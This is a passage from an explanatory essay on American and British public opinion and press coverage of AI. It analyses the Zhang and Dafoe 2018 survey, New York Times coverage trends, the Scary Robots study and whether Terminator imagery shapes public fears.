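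Two of these complaints still apply. Language models still produce false statements in a confident tone, and researchers still cannot fully explain how a network produces its answers. The complaint about unfamiliar situations also accurately described what delayed driverless cars.

Marcus's suggestion of a wall has not held up. The systems that write programs and prove publishable theorems in 2026 are descendants of the networks he criticised, mostly much larger and with further training. They can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which is the kind of transfer he thought they lacked. In Marcus's defence, many of them use tools that follow explicit rules, such as calculators and proof checkers, and DeepMind's AlphaProof was a hybrid of this sort. But the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 wrote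 their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal checker. Explicit rules were useful, but less necessary than Marcus had thought.

### Arvind Narayanan on AI snake oil

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a narrower claim that has lasted better. In a November 2019 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he complained that companies were using "AI" as a single label for products that had little in common. He sorted these products into three groups. Programs that recognize things such as faces or speech were improving quickly, and their accuracy could itself be a danger. Programs that automate judgement, for instance by detecting spam or hate speech, were imperfect but getting better. He called the third group snake oil because these programs claimed to predict what would happen to a person, such as who would commit a crime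 or do well in a job.

He had evidence for this last claim. In one contest, 160 teams of researchers received about 13,000 pieces of information on each of more than 4,000 families and tried to predict outcomes when the children were 15, such as their school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best machine learning entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables, and none was accurate. A commercial tool that American courts used to predict reoffending drew on 137 facts about a defendant and was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

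Better AI does not obviously solve this problem, because extra computing power cannot extract information that is missing from the data. A photograph of a cat contains everything a program needs to recognise the cat, but a file on a ten-year-old does not contain the accidents, friendships and teachers of the next five years. Narayanan was less successful at general forecasting. He said that experts put general AI about fifty years away and that even experts had usually been too optimistic. In mathematics, at least, the experts of 2016 turned out to be too pessimistic by decades.

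The three critics generally did well when they examined a particular product and asked what evidence there was that it worked, but they did worse when they predicted what AI would be unable to do later based on its failures at the time or the field's history of broken promises.

### Whether hype and alarm feed each other

In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but predicts a terrible future instead of a wonderful one. Brooks had also noticed this kind of criticism. For example, a company says its trucks will soon drive themselves, and a critic agrees and asks what will become of three million truckers. Both get attention, the company gets free advertising for its product's power, and nobody asks whether the trucks work. Vinsel thought criti-hype also drew attention away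 from duller problems that already existed.

Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 89% for taxi drivers and 79% for drivers of heavy trucks. They cited the driverless cars then in development as support, so anyone frightened by the figures was partly relying on the car makers' confidence. Musk expressed both confidence and fear, promising robotaxis within a year or two while warning that AI might destroy humanity.

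It is harder to show that hype and alarm cause each other. If hype bred alarm among the public, people who had heard most about automation should have been much more worried than people who had heard nothing, but Pew found a difference of only seven points in worry, compared with 29 points in enthusiasm. Nobody seems to have measured whether, conversely, warnings help to sell products or attract investors. This is plausible, but warnings that a product is dangerous may also drive customers away, and most Americans said they would not ride in a driverless car.

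Vinsel's observation is most useful as advice to check the technical claim first. People are wrong to use it as a refutation, arguing that because advertisers and alarmists both assume powerful AI, the assumption must be false. A drug company and a doctor who fears overdoses both assume that the drug is strong, and they can both be right. Knowing why people repeat a claim is a reason to look for better evidence, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

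That evidence differed from case to case. In 2017 there was little evidence that trucks would drive themselves within a few years, so people who worried about an imminent collapse in trucking jobs were relying on timetables from those selling the technology. For software that predicts crime or job performance, the evidence went against the sellers' claims. For programs that write and reason, the claims that sounded like hype in 2021 were more accurate than the dismissals. Some warnings, such as those of Wiener, Good and Bostrom, never relied on claims about the products of the day.

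## The 2018 survey of the American public

In 2017 Pew asked Americans about lost jobs and driverless cars, but not how dangerous they thought AI was compared with anything else. Zhang and Dafoe, of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, asked about this in June 2018, when the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults online for them. The same respondents ranked AI among other global risks, judged it on its own and forecast the arrival of much more capable machines, so their answers can show how low concern coexisted with wide suspicion.

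According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 who matched the adult population in sex, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers, partly to match how Americans had voted in 2016. These steps correct the obvious imbalances, but people who join an online survey panel may still be more comfortable with technology than other Americans.

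### Support for AI and for more capable machines

Respondents first read that AI means computer systems that do things that usually require human intelligence. Each then saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. The list had no weapons or programs for sentencing criminals, so it showed AI at its most useful, much as the Eurobarometer's definition of a robot had. YouGov then asked whether they supported or opposed the development of AI.

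The survey later asked the same about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person.

| | Developing AI | Developing HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 41% | 31% |
| Neither support nor oppose | 28% | 29% |
| Oppose | 22% | 27% |
| Don't know | 10% | 12% |

Support was ten points lower for the more capable machines, but opposition was only five points higher. In both cases, more than a third of the public expressed neither support nor opposition.

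Far more people agreed that AI needs careful management. Zhang and Dafoe took this statement from the Eurobarometer and asked a random third of the sample about AI, another third about robots and the rest about both. Agreement ranged from 82% to 84% across the three versions, a difference small enough to be chance, and 6% of the whole sample disagreed. The overall figure of 82% was lower than the European Union's 88% in 2017 because more Americans said they did not know (12%, compared with 5% of Europeans). Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places.

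### Whether advanced AI would be good for humanity

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to suppose that HLMI could exist one day, and to say what its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. They scored the answers from +2 to −2.

| Answer | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | +2 | 5.35% |
| On balance good | +1 | 21.28% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 21.00% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 22.38% |
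| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | −2 | 11.66% |
| Don't know | – | 18.25% |

So 34% expected harm and 27% expected good, and more than twice as many people chose the worst outcome as the best. The average score of the 81.67% who gave an opinion is

(2 × 5.35 + 21.28 − 22.38 − 2 × 11.66) ÷ 81.67 = −0.17,

which is the figure Zhang and Dafoe published. It is a mildly pessimistic result, about a sixth of the way from "neutral" to "on balance bad".

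Zhang and Dafoe compared the public's score with a score of 0.08 for the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016, who had divided 100% probability among the same five outcomes. The researchers' score is almost certainly too low. Zhang and Dafoe report that the researchers gave "extremely good" an average of 27% and "extremely bad" an average of 9%. These two outcomes alone contribute 2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.36. A total of 0.08 would require the researchers to have given "on balance bad" an average of 28 points more than "on balance good". But Grace and colleagues published medians of 10% for "on balance bad" and 25% for "on balance good".

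Scoring all five of Grace's medians gives 0.45, and scoring the medians that Zhang and colleagues collected from researchers in 2019 the same way gives 0.53. One possible explanation is that somebody divided the total by five, the number of outcomes, which would turn a true score of 0.40 into 0.08. If so, the gap between the public and the researchers was more than twice as wide as it appeared.

The two scores also measure different things. A member of the public who thought HLMI would probably turn out well, but saw a 10% chance of extinction, could tick only "on balance good", while a researcher with the same opinion could record the 10%. The 12% of the public who chose "extremely bad" is therefore not comparable with the researchers' average of 9%.

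### When a poll has no middle option

Americans appeared much more optimistic in a poll by Northeastern University and Gallup published in 2018. In it, 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work and live in the next ten years, and 23% expected a negative one. These shares add up to 100%, so the reported results include no neutral or undecided respondents.

In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 22% opposed the development of AI, close to the 23% who expected a negative effect. The two results would be consistent if nearly everyone without a firm view chose "mostly positive" when they had to take a side. The 77% who chose it would then consist of about 41% who favoured AI and 36% who neither favoured nor opposed it.

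This is only a possibility, because the questions differ in more than their answer options. People can expect AI to make daily life easier without wanting more AI, and those who have to choose between a hopeful and a pessimistic answer do not always choose the hopeful one. In the World Risk Poll a year later, which did allow for "neither", more North Americans expected AI mostly to harm people than mostly to help them. In the Northeastern and Gallup survey, 73% of respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, so at least half must have expected both a positive effect overall and a net loss of jobs.

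### AI among 15 global risks

The ranking of risks came at the very start of Zhang and Dafoe's survey, before respondents had read any definition of AI. Each person considered five risks drawn at random from 15, which Zhang and Dafoe had adapted from a World Economic Forum list. They defined a global risk as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least a tenth of the world's population. For each, respondents estimated the chance of it happening within ten years and rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). The averages were:

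| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 57% | 2.65 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 |
| Failure of regional or global governance | 55% | 2.46 |
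| Water crises | 54% | 2.90 |
| Food crises | 52% | 2.76 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and only the failure to address climate change had a lower average impact rating. The rankings are better evidence of what people were thinking about than of actual danger, since respondents placed infectious disease twelfth for likelihood about eighteen months before Covid-19 appeared.

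AI's average impact rating was low, but respondents were divided. About 15% of the 573 people who considered AI thought its harm would be catastrophic, the same share as for a global recession or a conflict between major countries, which both ranked well above AI. But 22% thought AI's harm would be minor or minimal, compared with 9% for a recession and 6% for a conflict.

### What a 45% chance means

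Americans gave AI a 45% chance of causing widespread harm within ten years, which was low only in comparison with the other 14 risks in the survey.

Zhang and Dafoe's commentary leads to nearly the same number by another route. They suppose that only HLMI could do harm on this scale. In that case,

chance of harm = chance of HLMI × chance of harm if HLMI exists.

The survey report puts the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would do widespread harm, if it existed, at 80%. Respondents gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing within ten years, so the overall chance of harm is 0.54 × 0.80, or about 43%. The published overall figure is 45%, which implies a slightly higher chance of harm if HLMI existed, 0.45 ÷ 0.54, or 83%. Taken literally, these figures mean Americans thought that HLMI would more likely than not exist by 2028 and would then very likely do widespread harm.

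Hardly anyone can have believed this. Only 34% of the same sample expected HLMI to be bad for humanity on balance, although a technology could do widespread harm and still do more good than harm. The assumption behind the 80% is also doubtful, because the survey described the risk as any consequences of AI that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". Mass unemployment caused by ordinary software could qualify.

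The percentages themselves are a bigger problem. The 15 likelihoods add up to 8.4, so the public apparently expected about eight global disasters in a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people think the world is in a worse state than it is, or that the answer scale misled them. The scale had seven bands, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%", with 40% to 60% in the middle. Respondents with no idea may choose the middle band because it looks neutral, and those who pick a band at random will also average 50%. Both kinds of answer pull the average estimate towards 50%, raising it for rare events and lowering it for near-certain ones.

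The Center for the Governance of AI replaced "don't know" answers with an overall average, which had a similar effect. The published numbers are consistent with an average of about 56% across all 15 risks. Without the replacement, the likelihood reported for the AI risk would have been 44%.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because respondents used the same scale for every risk. If anything, the bias towards the middle of that scale understated the difference people saw between AI and the other risks.

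### No worry, or worry about a later time

Zhang and Dafoe offer two possible explanations for the low ranking. The average American may not have regarded AI as a substantial global risk, or Americans may have worried about advanced AI in the long run but not in the next ten years.

The ranking by itself supports the first reading, that the public saw AI as harmless, but other answers in the survey do not. A third of the public expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to do more harm than good, and 35% of those who considered AI as a global risk thought its impact would be severe or catastrophic.

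The second reading, that people saw AI as a distant problem, explains how those people could still rank it low, but it is hard to reconcile with the public's expectation of HLMI within about a decade. Zhang and Dafoe report that the median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When they combined the answers using Grace's method, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' 2061. The public's definition of HLMI was easier to meet, but Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this could account for so large a gap.

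The 54% is partly an artefact of how Zhang and Dafoe handled missing answers. Respondents chose from the same seven bands, which Zhang and Dafoe converted to midpoints such as 50% and 70%, so no one could have answered 54%. That was the average answer, which they assigned to the 13% who said they did not know, and the median fell within this group. Among those who gave a forecast, the median choice was the middle band. About two-thirds of them chose that band or a higher one, so the public still expected HLMI far sooner than the researchers did.

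Zhang and Dafoe point out that the second reading still holds if people expected the machines soon and the harm years afterwards. That view is coherent, but another experiment in the survey suggests that respondents were not thinking carefully about dates. YouGov asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, and randomly specified 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period. The share who disagreed was 53%, 52%, 54% and 49% respectively, and the differences between the three periods were no larger than chance would produce. If people expected machines to overtake them at almost every task sometime between 2028 and 2068, their answers about jobs should have changed with the period. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected early disruption and later recovery, but that should have produced more optimism about 50 years than about 10.

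A third reading fits the evidence better: people answered each question separately, without reconciling their answers. Another part of the survey described 13 problems that AI might cause. One was the failure of AI in the military or in critical infrastructure, which some people feared "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die". On average, respondents gave this problem a 58% chance of affecting large numbers of people around the world within ten years. They had given the harmful consequences of AI in general only 45%. A failure that kills a tenth of humanity is one of those harmful consequences, so it cannot be more likely than they are. Some respondents probably had smaller failures in mind, such as a blackout. But describing a specific accident also makes it easier to imagine, and people tend to judge what they can imagine as more likely.

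On this reading, Americans could rank AI low and still expect harm from it without having a theory about when it would become dangerous. Many had little to say about AI when asked to weigh it against hurricanes and wars, but they readily agreed that something might go wrong when a question described how.

### Which products people thought used AI

Many respondents did not recognise AI in common products, so they were unlikely to have had a settled view of it. YouGov showed 493 respondents ten products, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked which ones used AI. Around 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri, and about the same share ticked social robots. Majorities also ticked driverless cars, smart speakers and drones that fly without a human controller. Only 36% ticked Google Search, 29% Google Translate and 28% the recommendations on Netflix or Amazon. Yet a Gallup poll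 that Zhang and Dafoe cited found that 85% of Americans used products of this kind.

Carelessness explains part of this. When YouGov asked a different group which products used robotics, 32% failed to tick "industrial robots used in manufacturing", which is hard to attribute to ignorance. People who rushed through the survey or took unusually long also ticked fewer boxes. All the figures are therefore probably too low. But carelessness should affect every product about equally, so it does not explain why so many more people ticked Siri than Netflix.

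The term "AI" seems to have affected people's answers. Other randomly assigned groups saw the same list with "AI" replaced by another term. Of those asked about automation, 52% thought that Google Search used it, as did 45% of those asked about machine learning. Many people evidently knew that search engines use some clever program, but applied the term "AI" only to things that talk or move by themselves.

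This also affects the ranking of risks. Respondents who rated AI as a global risk had no definition, and many were probably judging talking robots and driverless cars. Unsurprisingly, they thought these less likely than a hurricane to harm a tenth of the world's people within ten years. Respondents asked whether they supported AI had just read about spam filters and medical diagnosis, so the survey's results on support and risk partly concern different technologies.

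### Who should manage it

Respondents rated all 13 problems as important for governments and companies to manage, and their ratings varied less from problem to problem than researchers' ratings did a year later. The four problems that scored highest on importance and likelihood combined were surveillance, data privacy, cyber attacks, and fake or harmful content online. Respondents gave each of these a 66% to 69% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years. All four had been in the news. In the spring of 2018, for example, Facebook's chief executive testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users.

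Respondents ranked the fatal failure of critical systems last in importance and second to last in likelihood within the United States. They rated it as less important than AI systems that unintentionally act against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe presume that the failure, which would kill a tenth of humanity, would matter much more if it happened. They conclude that respondents marked down problems they considered improbable, even when the question was only about importance. If so, a low importance score does not show that people would be indifferent to the event.

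As with automation and jobs, respondents thought others were more likely to be harmed. They thought most of the problems were more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States. The difference was usually two or three percentage points, but it was almost eight for autonomous weapons.

Nearly all respondents wanted AI to be managed carefully, but no institution on the list had the confidence of half of them to do it. About four in ten had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, and only about a quarter had that much in the federal government. Confidence in institutions to develop AI was highest for university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). It was lowest for Facebook (19%), in which 41% had no confidence at all. A smaller pilot survey in 2017 had already found unusually low trust in Facebook,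 so the Cambridge Analytica scandal was not the only cause.

Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found in the same survey that confidence in companies, the American government or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI. Studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, have found a link between trust in institutions and support for the technology. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned this analysis beforehand, and each person rated only five of 15 institutions, so the survey measured trust only roughly. The result is still evidence against the idea that Americans were wary of AI mainly because they distrusted technology companies or the government. In 2018 many of them may not have connected the technology with the organisations building it.

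### Sex, education and income

The groups that did best out of technology liked AI most:

| Group | Support AI | Support HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 39% |
| Women | 35% | 25% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 59% | 47% |
| Household income below $30,000 | 33% | 24% |
| Computer science or programming experience | 58% | 45% |
| No such experience | 31% | 23% |

College graduates were also more likely to favour developing AI (57%) than people who had not gone beyond high school (29%). These characteristics overlap, because graduates tend to earn more and are more likely to have written a program. With the other characteristics held constant, experience of computing raised support for AI by 0.30 standard deviations, a college degree by 0.18, being a man by 0.17 and a high income by 0.16.

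Zhang and Dafoe suggest that support for AI was lower among people whose jobs were easier to automate, since in rich countries these are more often women, people with little education and people on low incomes. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Having a job made no difference to support, although people with jobs have the most to lose directly. Familiarity with computers had the largest effect and is at least as good an explanation, but people who already like technology are also more likely to study it.

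College graduates were more favourable to AI than people with a high school education when the survey described it with examples such as translators and spam filters. But once other characteristics were held constant, they were no more favourable to HLMI, meaning machines that could outdo people at almost everything.

Women in the general public were less willing than men to see HLMI developed, which contradicts critics who had described fear of AI as a male concern. Steven Pinker had linked fear of superhuman machines to male psychology, and the researcher Kate Crawford had argued that such fears appealed to privileged men who did not have to face AI's existing harms. These may still be fair descriptions of the people who wrote about the subject. The women surveyed were not necessarily thinking of extinction, because a woman who expected such machines to take her job would have answered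 in the same way.

### Whether warnings change minds

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether warnings could change what people wanted the government to do. All respondents read that the United States and China might be starting an arms race in AI. A randomly chosen quarter then read that the race could end in catastrophic accidents, with a quotation from Elon Musk calling it the most likely cause of a third world war. Another quarter read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who said that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization". A third group read an argument for staying ahead of China, and the rest read nothing more.

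Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of making the race worse. Among those who had read no further message, 49% agreed and 14% disagreed. Among those who had read Musk's warning, 46% agreed and 20% disagreed, a small but statistically significant shift. Neither Hawking's warning (50% and 13%) nor the argument for staying ahead had a measurable effect. Musk's warning may have had more effect because a war with China was easier to picture than the end of civilisation. But Hawking's quotation also included the reassurance that researchers "can create AI for the good of the world", so the test does not isolate the effect of the larger threat. In Emslie's 2025 test of messages about AI, extinction was again the theme that had the least effect.

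Americans have become much warier of AI. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about it rose suddenly in 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. Warnings may have contributed to the rise along with ChatGPT, because leading researchers began to speak of extinction in the same months. Pew's figures cannot separate the effect of using the technology from that of hearing the warnings.

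## Newspapers and stories about AI

People who thought the public was too afraid of AI usually blamed newspapers, films or both. Newspapers are easier to check because their articles are dated and on record.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz collected every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. They picked out some 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, 15 cents a time to read them. Three people rated each paragraph on how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, then ticked any hopes or concerns it contained from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and losing control of AI.

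The three readers often marked different concerns, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many readers must mark a concern for it to count. They tested the options on one concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one reader had marked with it.

| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Precision is the share of recorded cases that were real, and recall is the share of real cases that the rule caught. Fast and Horvitz required only one vote, because requiring two would have missed 41% of the real cases and many concerns were already rare. With this rule, about one in five recorded military concerns was a mistake. Perfect recall was guaranteed, because nobody looked for cases that all three readers had missed. Nobody checked whether one vote was as reliable for loss of control, which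 is probably harder to recognise than a weapon.

The share of the newspaper's articles that mentioned AI fell after the AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Hopes for healthcare and education became more common. But articles also became much more likely to mention lost jobs, and the share that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s.

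That last result rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. The early years must have had very few, so a few more or fewer articles would change the size of the increase. Readers' mistaken votes are less of a problem. If readers wrongly saw the concern in 1% of AI articles every year, a true fourfold rise from 1% to 4% would look like a 2.5-fold rise from 2% to 5%.

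The count of mentions also includes articles that spread the fear of losing control of AI as well as articles reporting that experts reject it. One of the paragraphs Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate the growing fear comes from the newspaper's 2009 article on the Asilomar panel, whose members mostly doubted that people would lose control.

The data for the years before 1986 consist only of short summaries of articles. Just 40 of these summaries mentioned AI. The earliest was from 1977, five years after Michie had asked computer scientists about a machine takeover. Another 247 mentioned robots, a word that in the 1950s often referred to guided missiles.

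### Whether a newspaper can stand in for the public

Fast and Horvitz used the New York Times as a proxy for public opinion because no other record of how a general audience thinks about AI goes back as far. To see whether the trend held elsewhere, they trained a program on the marked paragraphs to recognise talk of losing control of AI, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The trend on Reddit was much the same. This is some evidence that the pattern extended beyond the newspaper, but Reddit's users are not typical of the public, and many of them may have been discussing the same news.

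Polls offer a better check, and the New York Times's coverage matches only some of them. In 2018, nearly twice as many Americans supported developing AI as opposed it, close to the newspaper's ratio of optimistic to pessimistic articles. But more of those surveyed expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to be bad for humanity than good, and a year later more North Americans expected AI mostly to harm people than mostly to help them. In the British poll of March 2016, 36% saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and Robohub reported that 60% expected robots and AI to mean fewer jobs within ten years. By about that time, the New York Times had published only 231 mentions of loss of control since 1986.

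Editors print a story when something happens, such as a chess match or a crash. The amount of coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to how much readers are thinking about AI, but a poor guide to what they would say if a pollster asked about it.

The New York Times may also differ from the rest of the press. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 American articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, mainly because they worried more that it would magnify social biases. If that was also true earlier, the Times's coverage would have been more negative than that of many of its competitors. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covered five major newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and also found more favourable coverage than unfavourable.

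### Running shoes and chief executives

*An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined 760 articles about AI that six mainstream British outlets published over eight months in 2018. Nearly 60% were about new products, announcements or other initiatives from industry. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

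A third of the people and organisations cited in the articles came from industry, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. The press release for the study, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports this as a third of all articles, which is a different measure. A follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), found that academics made up about 17% of sources and government only about 5%. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles.

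Coverage like this could help explain why few people ranked AI among their worries. A reader who mostly met AI as a feature of a new phone had little reason to think of it as a public danger or a matter for government. But the coverage cannot easily explain why so many people expected harm when asked, because on that point the public was more pessimistic than the newspapers.

In 2020 Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested the complaint that the press was biased against AI and frightened the public with pictures from the Terminator films. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome", mainly because they feared it could terminate public discussion of AI before it began by keeping scientists from talking to journalists and the public. They ran news data from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores the emotional tone of text and found no support for the claim that coverage was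 negative.

The program has weaknesses for this purpose. Fast and Horvitz had used human readers partly because tone is different from optimism. A journalist can describe a machine that will put thousands out of work in neutral words. Software that reads text also misses pictures, which were half of the complaint. Still, Garvey and Maskal reached much the same answer as researchers who had used paid readers or studied the sources behind each story, and those methods have different weaknesses.

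Many researchers thought the press sensationalised AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quotes Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap", and describes computer scientists who complained privately about an obsession with killer robots. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, said that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

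Both accounts can be true. Articles about catastrophic risk were a small part of AI coverage, so even if nearly all of them carried a picture of a robot with red eyes, the average AI article could still have been a cheerful report on a product. Researchers would naturally remember the articles that made their field look sinister. Lipton's objection was to sensationalism, which can also appear in favourable articles.

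Coverage has since become gloomier. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of headlines which found that AI coverage increased and its negative sentiment grew stronger after ChatGPT's release. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites research which found that most AI headlines worldwide are neutral, but that negative ones outnumber positive ones. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and argue that alarmist language contributes to the public's fear. Headlines alone cannot show this, because editors may be responding to a fear their readers already have.

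### Eight hopes and fears

The best evidence on which stories people knew comes from a British survey, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019). It covered 1,078 people from an online panel run for the BBC, weighted to represent the population. Cave and Dihal had earlier argued that English-language stories about intelligent machines, in fiction and elsewhere, come down to four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, the hope of being free of chores is paired with the fear of becoming useless.

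The survey presented these as eight one-sentence scenarios in random order. Respondents rated their feelings about each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and Cave and colleagues counted 1 to 3 as worried and 8 to 10 as excited. They used the same cut-offs for ratings of how likely each scenario was to come true.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Excited | Worried | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
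| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Be so pleasing that we prefer it to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
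| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only the prospects of an easier life and of living forever excited more respondents than they worried. The survey also meant AI as a perfect friend and AI as a source of military strength to be hopeful prospects, but respondents evidently saw the drawbacks for themselves.

The survey supplied every scenario, so these answers measure suspicion. They also make people look more one-sided than they were, because anyone who felt both excited and worried had to choose a number in the middle. For each scenario, between 41% and 59% of respondents were counted as neither excited nor worried. The figures also leave out the people who knew least about AI, since the 15% who had not heard of it, or were not sure whether they had, answered none of these questions.

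Across the eight scenarios, the share of people who had heard of a scenario was almost unrelated to the share who worried about it, with a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI to each other, yet this worried as many people as the threat to jobs and relationships, which 55% had heard of. Familiarity with a scenario correlated much more strongly, at 0.82, with how likely people thought it was. Hearing a story repeatedly may make it more believable, or journalists and film-makers may prefer stories that already seem plausible. Eight scenarios are too few to be sure of either pattern, and some link between familiarity and worry does appear if the four hopes are left out.

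About 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, which may help to explain why people who expected harm did not make AI a priority. Some thought the technology would advance whatever anybody did. Others thought companies, scientists and politicians would never consult them, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### Whether The Terminator frightened the public

Many writers treat the influence of the Terminator films as obvious. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, Reynolds (2023) counts the series among the works that have shaped public views of intelligent machines. The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

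In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 44% of respondents had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, but they could have heard this from public figures such as Stephen Hawking rather than from fiction. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots and only 14 mentioned fiction. Of those 14, two named *The Terminator* and six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the term they were trying to define. People can forget where they picked up an idea, so the low count doesn't rule out an influence from fiction.

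The groups most likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than humans were not the most wary of AI. In Britain, 48% of men and 39% of women had heard this, as had 47% of better-off respondents and 39% of the rest. In the American survey of 2018, men and people with high incomes were the strongest supporters of AI. If films were the main source of fear, these groups should have been less supportive than others. However, they may also have known more about real computers, which could have cancelled out the films' effect.

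The fear is also older than the first Terminator film (1984). Wiener and Good published their warnings in the 1960s, and about half of those who answered Michie's question in 1972 saw at least a substantial risk of a takeover. Older fiction may have influenced them. In the New York Times, AI's association with science fiction peaked in the early 1990s, well before the rise in mentions of losing control of AI.

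In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing a frightening machine changes people's minds about AI. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both messages and some neither. Independently of the messages, respondents saw either no picture or one of three sets: the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or film villains that included a Terminator. They then said whether they supported developing, funding and banning AI, and Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

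The texts made a small difference. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful message and 2.41 after the alarming one, but neither differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who had read no message. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful message, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one, though even this group slightly favoured AI. These were the extremes of 16 fairly small groups, so the gap between them probably exaggerates the effect.

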